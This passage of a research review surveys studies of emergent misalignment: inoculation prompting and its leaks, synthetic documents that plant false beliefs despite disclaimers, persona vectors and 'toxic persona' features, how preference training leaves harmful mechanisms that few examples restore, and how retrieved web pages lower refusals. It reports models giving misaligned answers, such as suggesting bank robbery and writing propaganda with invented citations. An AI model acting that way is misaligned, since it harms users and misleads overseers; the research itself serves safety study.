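Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the misalignment was really gone by asking the standard eight questions again, with wording or formatting that resembled the training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cues from training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only, GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary replies, GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25% |
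| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary replies, GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes, GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the original result. When the user mentioned preparing materials for a class, the GPT-4.1 model trained on the teaching data sometimes gave sexist or otherwise misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. GPT-4o barely showed this, at 0.3%, and models trained on secure code didn't show it at all. At least in GPT-4.1, then, the stated purpose confined most of the misalignment to conversations that mentioned a similar purpose.

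The second row also affects how to read the experiments on diluted data. Adding a few ordinary replies made the model look almost perfectly safe on standard questions, but it still gave misaligned answers a quarter of the time when asked to format them as Python. Graham and colleagues' diluted economics models may likewise have kept more of their slant in conversations that resemble the economics questions.

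Inoculated models sometimes showed the trained behavior under instructions that didn't ask for it, or even ruled it out. After training with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under innocent ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Those instructions had no such effect on the original model. Dubiński and colleagues also used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to inoculate against the Hitler biography. Without an instruction, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training instruction restored, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Some did so even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the identity returned only under nearly identical wording,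 so these failures vary a great deal.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that a prompt's meaning mattered little, this time with an invented word that marked a "quarantine" setting. Using the word in a prompt raised a misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and negating the prompt often still triggered the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal activity closer to that of the training prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did.

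Leaks seem smaller when the model's reasoning is part of its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that described this as a game. When the test included the same instruction, 6.3% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 3.1% if the training answers had included reasoning, such as a remark that the user wanted a wrong answer. Training models on their own answers also helped GPT-4.1, but not every model. Both conditions are closer to how Anthropic uses the technique, which may be why it works better for Anthropic.

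Removing a bad habit also doesn't teach a model the behaviour that should replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, even though the technique is meant to stop them from endorsing it. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation weakened restraint by making the model more willing to misbehave on request, even if its default behaviour had improved.

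### False documents that carry a disclaimer

A request comes before the harmful text and gives the assistant a reason to write it, while a disclaimer is an assessment of the text. Experiments with disclaimers have been much less encouraging than those with requests.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to make a model believe something false. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them. Some claims were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and some were about invented news events.

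They then tested how deeply the model held each belief in three ways.

- **Use in related reasoning.** A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that figure when it writes software for an oven, and should let it affect an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
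- **Similarity to genuine knowledge.** They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and checked which group the false claim fell into.

The plausible claims generally passed all three tests. Longer reasoning made little difference, and models sometimes tried to persuade their debate opponent. Absurd claims held up less well. A model might use the inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, then identify it as an error in someone else's text. The researchers also trained a stricter probe to tell false claims from true ones. It picked out most of the false claims but missed the most plausible false news events.

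These models had learned more than particular phrasing. The first two tests closely match spread and steadiness under challenge, two conditions of the working standard for value adoption. But Slocum and colleagues tested only factual beliefs, and they list beliefs about values as a gap in their work.

The researchers next put a notice at the top of every document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and that somebody had added it to the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both reduced the models' belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. A notice that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" did no better. The models understood the notices, since they could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. Making the sources seem more credible, by replacing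 unknown people and institutions with famous ones, made no difference either.

One variation did prevent belief. The researchers trained the model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a stated set of false facts was true, and when they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents reduced belief, especially in absurd claims, but didn't reliably prevent it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction in the conversations made the training affect a role the model was playing rather than its normal, truthful character.

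Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, found that warnings on code failed in a similar way. Before fine-tuning, a model with 3 billion parameters produced vulnerable code in 16.7% of its answers. This rose to 83.3% after training on vulnerable code presented as correct, and to 76.7% after training on such code labelled "DO NOT USE" or "INSECURE". The difference between the two kinds of training wasn't statistically significant. Training on prose that described the weaknesses without showing any code raised the rate only to 33.3%.

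Every answer from the model trained on labelled code contained the warning. Enkhbayar concludes that the model had learned the warning and the code as a single pattern, and did not treat the warning as a reason to avoid the code. This makes sense if the warning was part of the text the model was trained to write. The same words in a user's request might have had a different effect. The experiment is small and covers only code, so it's weak evidence about how a leading model would treat a warning on a manifesto.

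### Earlier work on toxicity tags

Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it is an older idea than inoculation prompting. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used the Perspective classifier to score the toxicity of text in a pretraining corpus. They put a notice such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the samples that scored at least 0.5, and a corresponding non-toxic notice before most samples that scored below 0.1. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters.

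In tests that sampled 25 continuations of each RealToxicityPrompts sentence opening, training on labelled text reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation by about 61% compared with ordinary pretraining, to as low as 14%. Replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones reduced it by only 17%. The models trained on labelled text also became slightly better at recognising offensive language, unlike many models trained on filtered text.

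Most of the reduction appeared only when the researchers also put the non-toxic notice before the new sentence opening. The labels gave them a way to ask for harmless text but did little to change what the model wrote by default. That may be enough for a developer who controls every prompt, but it is a poor safeguard for a model that anyone can download, since a user could leave out the notice or ask for toxic text.

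### Explanations and verdicts

These results may differ because a frame changes what a model learns only when it explains why someone produced the text, not when it just labels the text as bad. For example, a request for insecure code to use in a class gives a reason for the code, while a "DO NOT USE" label only condemns it. None of these studies tested this hypothesis directly.

Explaining why a document exists is probably not enough. Slocum and colleagues' short notice said that somebody had written the documents to deceive models, and models still learned plausible claims from them. The explanation may need to cover why the model itself is producing the words. A request or an instruction to pretend does this, because it gives the assistant a reason to write something it wouldn't otherwise write or believe. A notice about a document's origin doesn't give the assistant any role.

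The toxicity tags support the hypothesis less clearly. Some, such as "This is a toxic post", were verdicts, while others asked for toxic text outright. Together they gave the researchers some control over the output, but the wording was chosen at random, so the results don't show which kind was responsible. Arbitrary prompts are a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because Riché and Warncke found that such prompts can limit the spread of a trait without explaining anything.

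The difference may also lie in what the model is learning. A false claim about baking contains everything a model needs to repeat it, and a disclaimer doesn't remove that information. Insecure code doesn't state its author's malice. If the model has to infer malice from the sort of person who would write the code, a better explanation for the code can block that inference. Disclaimers would then do little to stop a model from learning false claims, but might do more to stop it from picking up bad values.

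The existing experiments can't separate these possibilities, because those on requests mostly measured character, while those on disclaimers measured beliefs or copied code. A better experiment would use one set of harmful texts and vary both whether the framing states a purpose for the text or a judgment of it, and whether the text appears as a document or as the assistant's own reply. It would then test the model's grasp of facts and its choices separately.

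### An annotated corpus of extremist texts

Consider a collection of extremist pamphlets in which every text begins with a note calling it false and hateful. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on it would learn the pamphlets' contents and style almost as well as without the notes. It might reject the wildest conspiracy theories, but still absorb a plausible falsehood, such as that a minority owns most of the country's banks. The notes would do least for exactly the claims that readers are least likely to question. (People's beliefs don't always follow warnings either, as a later section explains.)

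A corpus that gave the assistant a purpose for writing extremist material should better protect its character. Each example could show a moderator asking for a sample recruiting leaflet to train a detection tool, and the assistant supplying one with a short explanation of why the moderator needs it. The model should then learn how such leaflets work without becoming more hostile in other conversations to the minority they target. It might still repeat some of the leaflets' false claims, so the corpus would need to correct those separately.

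The leaks suggest that any remaining hostility would probably appear in conversations that resemble the training requests, and a moderation tool has such conversations every day. Developers would need to test the tool on moderators' ordinary questions, such as which posts to remove and which users to ban, as well as on general conversation. Varied requests and written reasoning might reduce the problem, though the requests in the teaching dataset already varied and GPT-4.1 still leaked.

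Annotators would also make mistakes. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) measured the effect of misplacing the inoculation prompt. Leaving it off bad examples made the unwanted behaviour leak more, while adding it to clean ones changed comparatively little. This favours annotating texts when in doubt, which would be a useful rule for extremist material because classifiers and definitions often disagree about what counts as extremist.

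None of the experiments described here used an annotated corpus of extremist texts. The toxicity tags are the closest in method, but they labelled rudeness rather than ideology. Wichers and colleagues used Reddit replies written to persuade, which are closer in subject, but they scored the model's replies for harassment and persuasiveness, not for the views expressed. Sam and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also added context to harmful text in their pretraining studies, but they mainly measured refusals. A trial with extremist texts would also have to put the landlord's question to the model to see whether it ranks applicants from the minority last.

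## What changes inside a model that takes on a viewpoint

Most of the tests described so far evaluate a model by what it writes. Researchers can also record its activations while it works, to try to distinguish a model that can predict how a racist would answer from one that has begun to answer that way. But a model needs some internal representation of contempt just to recognize contempt in a post, and the probes in the 4chan experiment measured that kind of recognition.

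It therefore matters when the representation is active. Suppose researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to contempt for a minority. If the direction is active while the model reads a hateful pamphlet, this shows only that the model has recognised the contempt. It would be much more worrying if the direction were active while the model ranked a landlord's applicants with no pamphlet in its context. Researchers can measure the activity separately over the text the model reads, at the last token before it replies, and over the reply. They can also ask a model the same neutral questions before and after training, so that any difference must come from the weights.

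### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method and apply it to four traits, including evil and sycophancy. For evil, it works like this:

1. Write two opposing prompts, one telling the model to harm and manipulate people and the other telling it to be harmless.
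2. Have the model answer the same questions under both prompts, for instance what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Have another model score the answers, and discard any that are incoherent or don't show the intended character.
4. Record the activations at one layer of the network, and average them over all the tokens of the remaining answers in each group.
5. Subtract one average from the other.

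v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average for the evil answers, h̄⁻ is the average for the harmless ones, and v is the persona vector. Because both sets of answers are to the same questions, the subtraction should cancel most of what they share, such as topic and grammar, and leave the difference in character.

To find out how far any other activation h lies in the evil direction, researchers project it onto the vector:

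projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. If the evil answers average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (1, −1), then v is (3, 4), which has length 5. The evil answers have an average projection onto v of 4.8, and the harmless ones −0.2. Suppose a model's ordinary answers average (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (2, 2) afterwards. Their projection rises from 0.6 to 2.8, so fine-tuning has shifted them toward the evil answers by 2.2, which is 44% of the gap between the harmless and evil projections.

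Steering a model along v makes its answers more evil, which shows that the direction affects behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Developers can also use the vectors to screen training data. If a dataset's example replies have an average projection of 3.0 onto v, and the model's own replies to the same questions average 0.6, training on the examples should push the model towards evil. The developer could then remove the replies with the highest projections.

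A projection isn't always a reliable guide to behaviour, though. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar direction on models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice. They paraphrased the eight standard questions, or added a few random tokens to the end, and checked whether the projection predicted how malicious the answers became. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, depending on the model and how the questions were changed. A direction fitted directly to each model's scores on 822 other questions predicted better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75.

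Finding an evil direction in a model is also not evidence that the model is evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, at 17 points during its pretraining. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training, and even these early ones could steer the finished assistant. A model apparently learns what an evil speaker is like long before anyone trains it to be helpful.

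### The characters behind broad misalignment

A persona vector measures only a trait that researchers have chosen in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of broad misalignment without first choosing a trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and, in separate runs, on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject such as health, law or car maintenance. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

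The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They compared each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They steered the model with each of these separately and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

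The researchers call the most effective feature "toxic persona." In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning amplified characters the model had learned in pretraining. This adds evidence from inside the model to the explanation that the model infers who is speaking. Some models that reason in writing named such a character in their reasoning, for instance a "bad boy persona". More than one character was involved. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

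Activity in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning, rising when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The change was surprisingly easy to reverse. The researchers took the model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples (200 according to another part of the paper), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned after the same number of steps, but the model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. The unrelated advice seems to have mostly stopped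 the misalignment from spreading beyond code, without fully undoing the effect of the original training.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the features that fine-tuning on bad advice had weakened. The one that fell most is normally active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and is more active when the model answers as the assistant than as a user. Restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Weakening features of this kind in the original GPT-4o often did little harm. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to strengthen a bad character as well as weaken the assistant's usual one, and losing the usual character isn't enough to produce a bad one.

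### Why a narrow lesson becomes a broad one

None of this explains why training changes the model's general character when a narrow habit would fit the examples just as well. A model could learn to give bad advice about cars and stay helpful about everything else.

According to Graham and colleagues' summary, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that a broad persona is the easier solution for the model. One possible reason is that a narrow habit requires the model to learn both to give bad advice about cars and not to do so elsewhere. A general change of character needs no such restriction, and the model has already learned that character in pretraining.

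Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026), attribute the spread to superposition, the same overlap between directions that may explain the 4chan results. Strengthening one feature also strengthens those that overlap with it. In the simplest case, if training moves the activations a distance d along feature i, the projection onto feature j changes by

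d · (v_i · v_j)

where both vectors have length one. If the directions for bad car advice and for malice had a cosine of 0.3, a push of 10 towards the first would also be a push of 3 towards the second. If they were at right angles, the malice wouldn't change.

Both explanations depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning, and neither requires it to have formed a new goal. They may describe the same thing, since a persona could be a cluster of overlapping directions. Traits of the same sort of character tend to appear together in text, and Graham and colleagues cite work in which correlations in the training data determined which features interfere.

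The persona and overlap explanations predict different changes in behaviour. If the model adopts a persona, its behaviour should change wherever that sort of person would act differently, even on distant subjects. If overlap is responsible, the change should also reach neighbouring features that no character connects. The right-leaning economics model that came to prefer starboard over port looks more like overlap. Researchers could test this more cleanly by training small models from scratch and separately controlling which traits share a direction and which appear in the same characters.

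Some experiments support the idea that the broad solution is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but did less harm elsewhere. They found no clear example, though they may not have reached a different solution. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, had more success when they deleted a small set of weights that contribute to broad misalignment before fine-tuning the model. The model could still learn the narrow bad habit, but it became less misaligned on other subjects. So a model can learn the narrow solution, even if ordinary training doesn't usually find it.

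Pretraining data may also affect how far the effects of later training spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) used artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. When pretraining included more of the misaligned version, the effects of narrow training on a hard task spread further. Measured relative to the effect on the task itself, the spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. If that holds for real text, exposure to harmful material could make a model easier to corrupt later, even if the model behaves well in the meantime.

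Li and colleagues object to the persona explanation altogether. They measured how far each question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that data tended to get more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which reduces much of the noise, so distance probably predicts the answer to any single question less well.

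They also found that there is no universal direction for misalignment. In one OLMo model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those produced by medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. The format of the data explains part of the difference. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice produced about half as much misalignment.

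Li and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment isn't a general evil persona, partly because models that were only told to be evil showed almost no average relationship between distance and malice. But the relationship varied greatly between models. In OLMo, it was as strong with the evil prompt as with fine-tuning (−0.66 and −0.65), while in Google's Gemma the evil prompt produced a strong relationship in the opposite direction. An explicit order to be evil also applies equally to every question, whereas a character learned from examples might appear more readily in familiar settings. The results are strong evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, but they don't rule out a character that some questions bring out more than others.

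### What preference training leaves in place

If pretraining supplies these characters, post-training might either remove them or merely keep them quiet. An early answer came from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who studied GPT-2 before and after preference training with DPO against toxic language. In GPT-2, part of each layer computes

output = Σ σ(x · k_i) v_i

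Here x is the current activation. Each unit i has a key k_i, which determines how strongly the unit responds to x, and a value v_i, which the unit adds to the activation when it responds. The function σ lets positive responses through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues found that some of these values made insults and swear words more likely.

DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke it, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Many small changes elsewhere in the model shifted the activations just enough that the toxic key vectors no longer responded. Making seven of those key vectors ten times larger returned the score to 0.458. DPO had bypassed the toxic mechanism without removing it, which helps explain why people can easily undo a model's safety training.

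GPT-2 is small and very old, and later work has complicated the findings from it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models, including one with 8 billion parameters, and found that suppressing a few toxic units only partly explains how DPO reduces toxicity. In OLMo 3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that training on example conversations didn't weaken the effect of the evil vector. DPO weakened it, but the vector remained usable.

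Orgad and colleagues studied models of 8 to 32 billion parameters by deleting individual weights. To choose them, they estimated how much the loss L on a harmful answer would change if a weight w were set to zero:

change in loss ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

A large positive value means the weight helps to produce the answer. The researchers deleted weights that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones. These made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

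After the weights were deleted, the models produced far less harmful material, even when an attacker had written the start of the answer. Deleting weights identified from requests for malware also reduced hate speech. But the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. This is good evidence that knowing about harmful material and producing it depend on partly different weights, as instrumental exposure would require. The models also became overcautious and refused some harmless questions about money. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the old behaviour, so the knowledge was still there.

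The separation was much clearer in models that had been through safety training than in base models. In OLMo 3 it grew gradually during post-training, especially after preference training. This partly revises the conclusion from GPT-2. Preference training still leaves the harmful capability in the model, but it seems to reorganise the weights that produce it as well as bypass them.

### What activations can show about endorsement

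Internal evidence is most useful for the first two conditions of the working standard, persistence and spread. If the toxic persona feature is more active on unrelated questions after fine-tuning, the change is in the weights and extends beyond the training subject. Researchers can detect this before the model's answers get worse, and steering can show that the feature helps cause the worse answers.

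The evidence on steadiness gives less support to the idea that these models have adopted values. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, changing the random tokens at the end of a question shifted its average malice score by 51 to 74 points out of 100. If a person's hatred came and went with a meaningless syllable, we would doubt that it was a conviction. The easy reversal with 120 examples also suggests that the change is shallow, though it can still do damage while it lasts.

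Activations alone can't show that a model endorses a view, because the same feature may be active when it reads a villain's words and when it speaks as the villain. The feature's name is also only the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate it. Researchers could get stronger evidence by steering a model while it makes a choice. For example, they could have a fine-tuned model rank the landlord's applicants, then subtract the direction for contempt and have it rank them again. If applicants from the minority moved up the list, and subtracting random directions didn't have this effect, contempt was probably lowering their rank. This would be good evidence of a preference on the dispositional view, while on the role-play view it would show which character was doing the ranking. None of these studies tried this with extremist material.

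### Forecasting the change from the data

A model's activations before fine-tuning can partly predict how a dataset will change it. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's activations on a set of test questions to predict how harmless its answers would be after fine-tuning, and explained between 22% and 52% of the variation. But this requires access to the model's internals, which companies that fine-tune a commercial model usually don't have.

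In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict, mainly by reading the data, whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. They posed more than 5,000 of these forecasting questions and found the answers by fine-tuning 17 models on 32 datasets and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 16 failures.

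Leading models were poor at predicting whether the failure would increase when they were only shown the data and asked. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen case where the failure increased above one where it didn't, was between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Models asked to predict their own behaviour did slightly worse than guessing.

A more structured system did much better. An AI auditor read 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples, and the system rated how coherently they pushed towards the failure in question and how broadly towards general misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the failure was in other fine-tuned models and how often the model already showed it. The AUROC was 0.80 on new datasets and on models more capable than any used to build the system. The formula relied mostly on the rating for general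 misbehaviour, which fits the idea that the character a dataset implies matters more than its subject.

The system's accuracy was 69.7% on a test set where half the cases were failures, but only about 22% of the original test cases were failures. At that failure rate, if the system caught 70% of the failures and wrongly flagged 30% of the other cases, it would correctly flag 154 of every 1,000 cases and wrongly flag 234, so about three in five alarms would be false. That is good enough for deciding which datasets to examine more closely, but not for rejecting one automatically.

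Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter training data. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset that had passed OpenAI's moderation screening, and removed suspicious examples with a classifier that was given the forecast. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added the least misalignment for three of the four models tested and tied for the least on the other. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

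Filtering also had no clear benefit in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour. GPT-4.1's misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full dataset, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the forecaster may be better at assessing a whole dataset than at identifying the examples that cause misalignment, and that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation.

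## What reading harmful material during a task does to a model's answers

A deployed model can encounter extremist text without further training. A moderation tool reads the posts it judges, and an assistant with web search reads the pages its searches return. In retrieval, the model or the software around it writes a query, a search engine or database returns documents, and the software copies their text into the context. The copied text, like anything else in the context, doesn't change the model's weights.

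The text can still outlast the conversation. Some assistants save notes to a memory, which the software copies into later conversations. Developers may train a later model on conversation logs, or on web pages where people have posted a model's answers. Otherwise, a change caused by retrieved text can't meet the first condition for value adoption, which is that the change persists when the material is absent.

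A moderation tool has hateful posts in its context all day, so it matters how those posts affect its answers while they are there. Context can have a large effect. In the economics experiments, five left-leaning answers in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1's answers about three-quarters as far as fine-tuning did.

### Refusals fall when a model can search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested five models without retrieval, with retrieval from Wikipedia and with web search. Four were open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Some questions invited a stereotype, such as that an older person must have a bad memory, and others asked for help with something harmful. For comparison, they also tested "uncensored" copies of the open models, with the internal direction that produces refusals removed.

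These are some of the refusal rates, using one of the two web-search systems in the study:

| Model and type of question | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search | Uncensored, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stereotypes | 96% | 52% | 53% | 75% |
| Llama, stereotypes | 80% | 50% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, stereotypes | 91% | 84% | 79% | – |
| Qwen, harmful requests | 90% | 62% | 67% | 10% |
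| Llama, harmful requests | 82% | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini, harmful requests | 75% | 68% | 57% | – |

On stereotype prompts, Gemma and Llama with access to Wikipedia refused less often than their uncensored copies did without it. On harmful requests, the uncensored copies were usually still the worst. The answers also became more stereotyped. On a scale from 1 to 5, where lower scores mean more stereotyping, Gemma's score fell from 4.83 to 2.22 with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 4.28 to 3.54.

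When Yu and colleagues let Llama retrieve a single Wikipedia document, its refusals and scores dropped noticeably. Letting it search four times, for ten documents each time, lowered them only slightly more. An improved version that found the right documents about three times as often as the ordinary four-search version was no less safe, and often slightly safer.

On 250 harmless prompts, Llama scored 4.39 without retrieval and 4.45 with web search, a difference small enough to be chance. Retrieval did make the model's answers worse when the request itself was harmful or invited prejudice.

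These models probably knew the stereotypes before they read Wikipedia, and became more willing to answer. The experiment also changed the models' instructions, because a model with a search tool is told to search and then answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that these instructions may conflict with the model's safety training, or that retrieved text makes the task look like summarising information rather than judging a request. Reminding the model to consider ethics helped, but usually not enough. With web search, the reminder raised Gemma's refusals on stereotypes from 53% to 79%, still well below 96%.

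### Pages that argue against the harmful act

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated the effect of a page's content from the effect of having a search tool. They took 320 harmful requests from an existing safety test and found 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. A language model rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (directly helps with it). Eight open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) then fetched a page and answered the request. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Two people rescored 400 of them and broadly agreed.

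| Page in the context | Average of eight models | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.02 |
| On an irrelevant subject | 1.72 | 2.19 | 1.36 |
| Relevant, opposes the act | 2.25 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
| Relevant, neutral | 2.71 | 3.48 | 2.61 |
| Relevant, supports the act | 2.91 | 3.62 | 2.81 |

Answers were more harmful on average when the model had retrieved a page warning against the harmful act than when it had no page. The effect appeared in seven of the eight models and was statistically reliable in five. An irrelevant page had almost no effect on average, so the subject of the page seems to matter more than the presence of retrieved text.

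The way the page reached the model also mattered. Averaged over all stances, harmfulness was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.47 when the researchers simply pasted the same text into the prompt. If the model fetched the page first, for a harmless reason, and received the harmful request afterwards, the score was 2.44. Nawal and colleagues think that a model which has already started work on a harmful request becomes less likely to refuse it. They summarise the increase over having no page like this:

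increase ≈ α + β · B + γ · s

B is 1 if the model fetches the page while answering the harmful request and 0 if it fetched the page earlier. The stance s runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for a supporting one. The averages give β = 2.66 − 2.44 = 0.22 and γ = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. An opposing page fetched during the request raises the score by 0.45. This should equal α + β, so α is about 0.23. By this rough estimate, a page on the subject adds 0.23 to the score, plus 0.22 if the model fetches it during the request and up to 0.66 if it supports the act.

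The effect was much smaller in several commercial models. With requests for copyrighted text excluded, an opposing page raised the score by 0.09 for GPT-4 and by 0.07 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. These models refused nearly every request without a page and still refused most with one. The increase was larger in two other commercial models, at 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are now old, and the study doesn't show how today's leading models would do.

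### Where the harmful details came from

A page that opposes an act might still describe how to do it, and the model might just copy the description. Nawal and colleagues checked for this in two Qwen models, using 100 requests for each. An opposing page made the answer more harmful in 26 cases for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. When GPT-4o scored the pages as if they were answers, they averaged 2.35 and 1.93. The models' answers averaged 4.15 and 4.29, so most of the harmful content in the answers wasn't on the pages.

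Around nine in ten three-word sequences in the answers didn't appear on the page. That alone proves little, because the same could be true of a close paraphrase. A better comparison is with the answers that the same models gave with their refusals disabled and no page to read. The harmful answer's vocabulary was closer to this uncensored answer than to the page in 79% of the 14 cases compared for the smaller model and 91% of the 11 for the larger, though these are small samples.

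For example, without a page to read, Llama 3.1 refused to write a propagandistic encyclopedia passage claiming that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas. After reading a fact-checking article that debunked the claim, it wrote the passage and added citations that weren't in the article.

The researchers also edited the pages. They estimated how likely the model was to begin its answer with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry".

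| Page in the context | Smaller Qwen | Larger Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Same page, harmful terms replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Irrelevant page | 77% | 79% |

Replacing the terms for the harmful subject restored most of the refusals, even though the page kept its warnings and sentence structure. The measure is crude, since it also counts openings such as "I" and "As", and the researchers chose these cases because the page had made the answers worse. But comparing the original and edited pages gives good evidence that the subject matter was responsible. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page about bombs or propaganda activates related knowledge in the model, whatever the page's author thinks of the subject. This "topical activation" is still a guess, since they didn't trace it inside the network.

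### Weakened restraint or borrowed values

These results look much more like weakened restraint than adopted values, and neither study found that a model had developed new preferences. Articles for and against the harmful act both raised compliance. If the models had adopted the views they read, an article exposing a lie would have made them less likely to repeat it. Much of the harmful detail in their answers also came from their training rather than from the articles.

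The scores don't show whether the extra 0.66 for supporting pages reflects persuasion or only instructions the model could work from. The pages also differed in ways other than stance, including length and authority, which may also have affected the scores.

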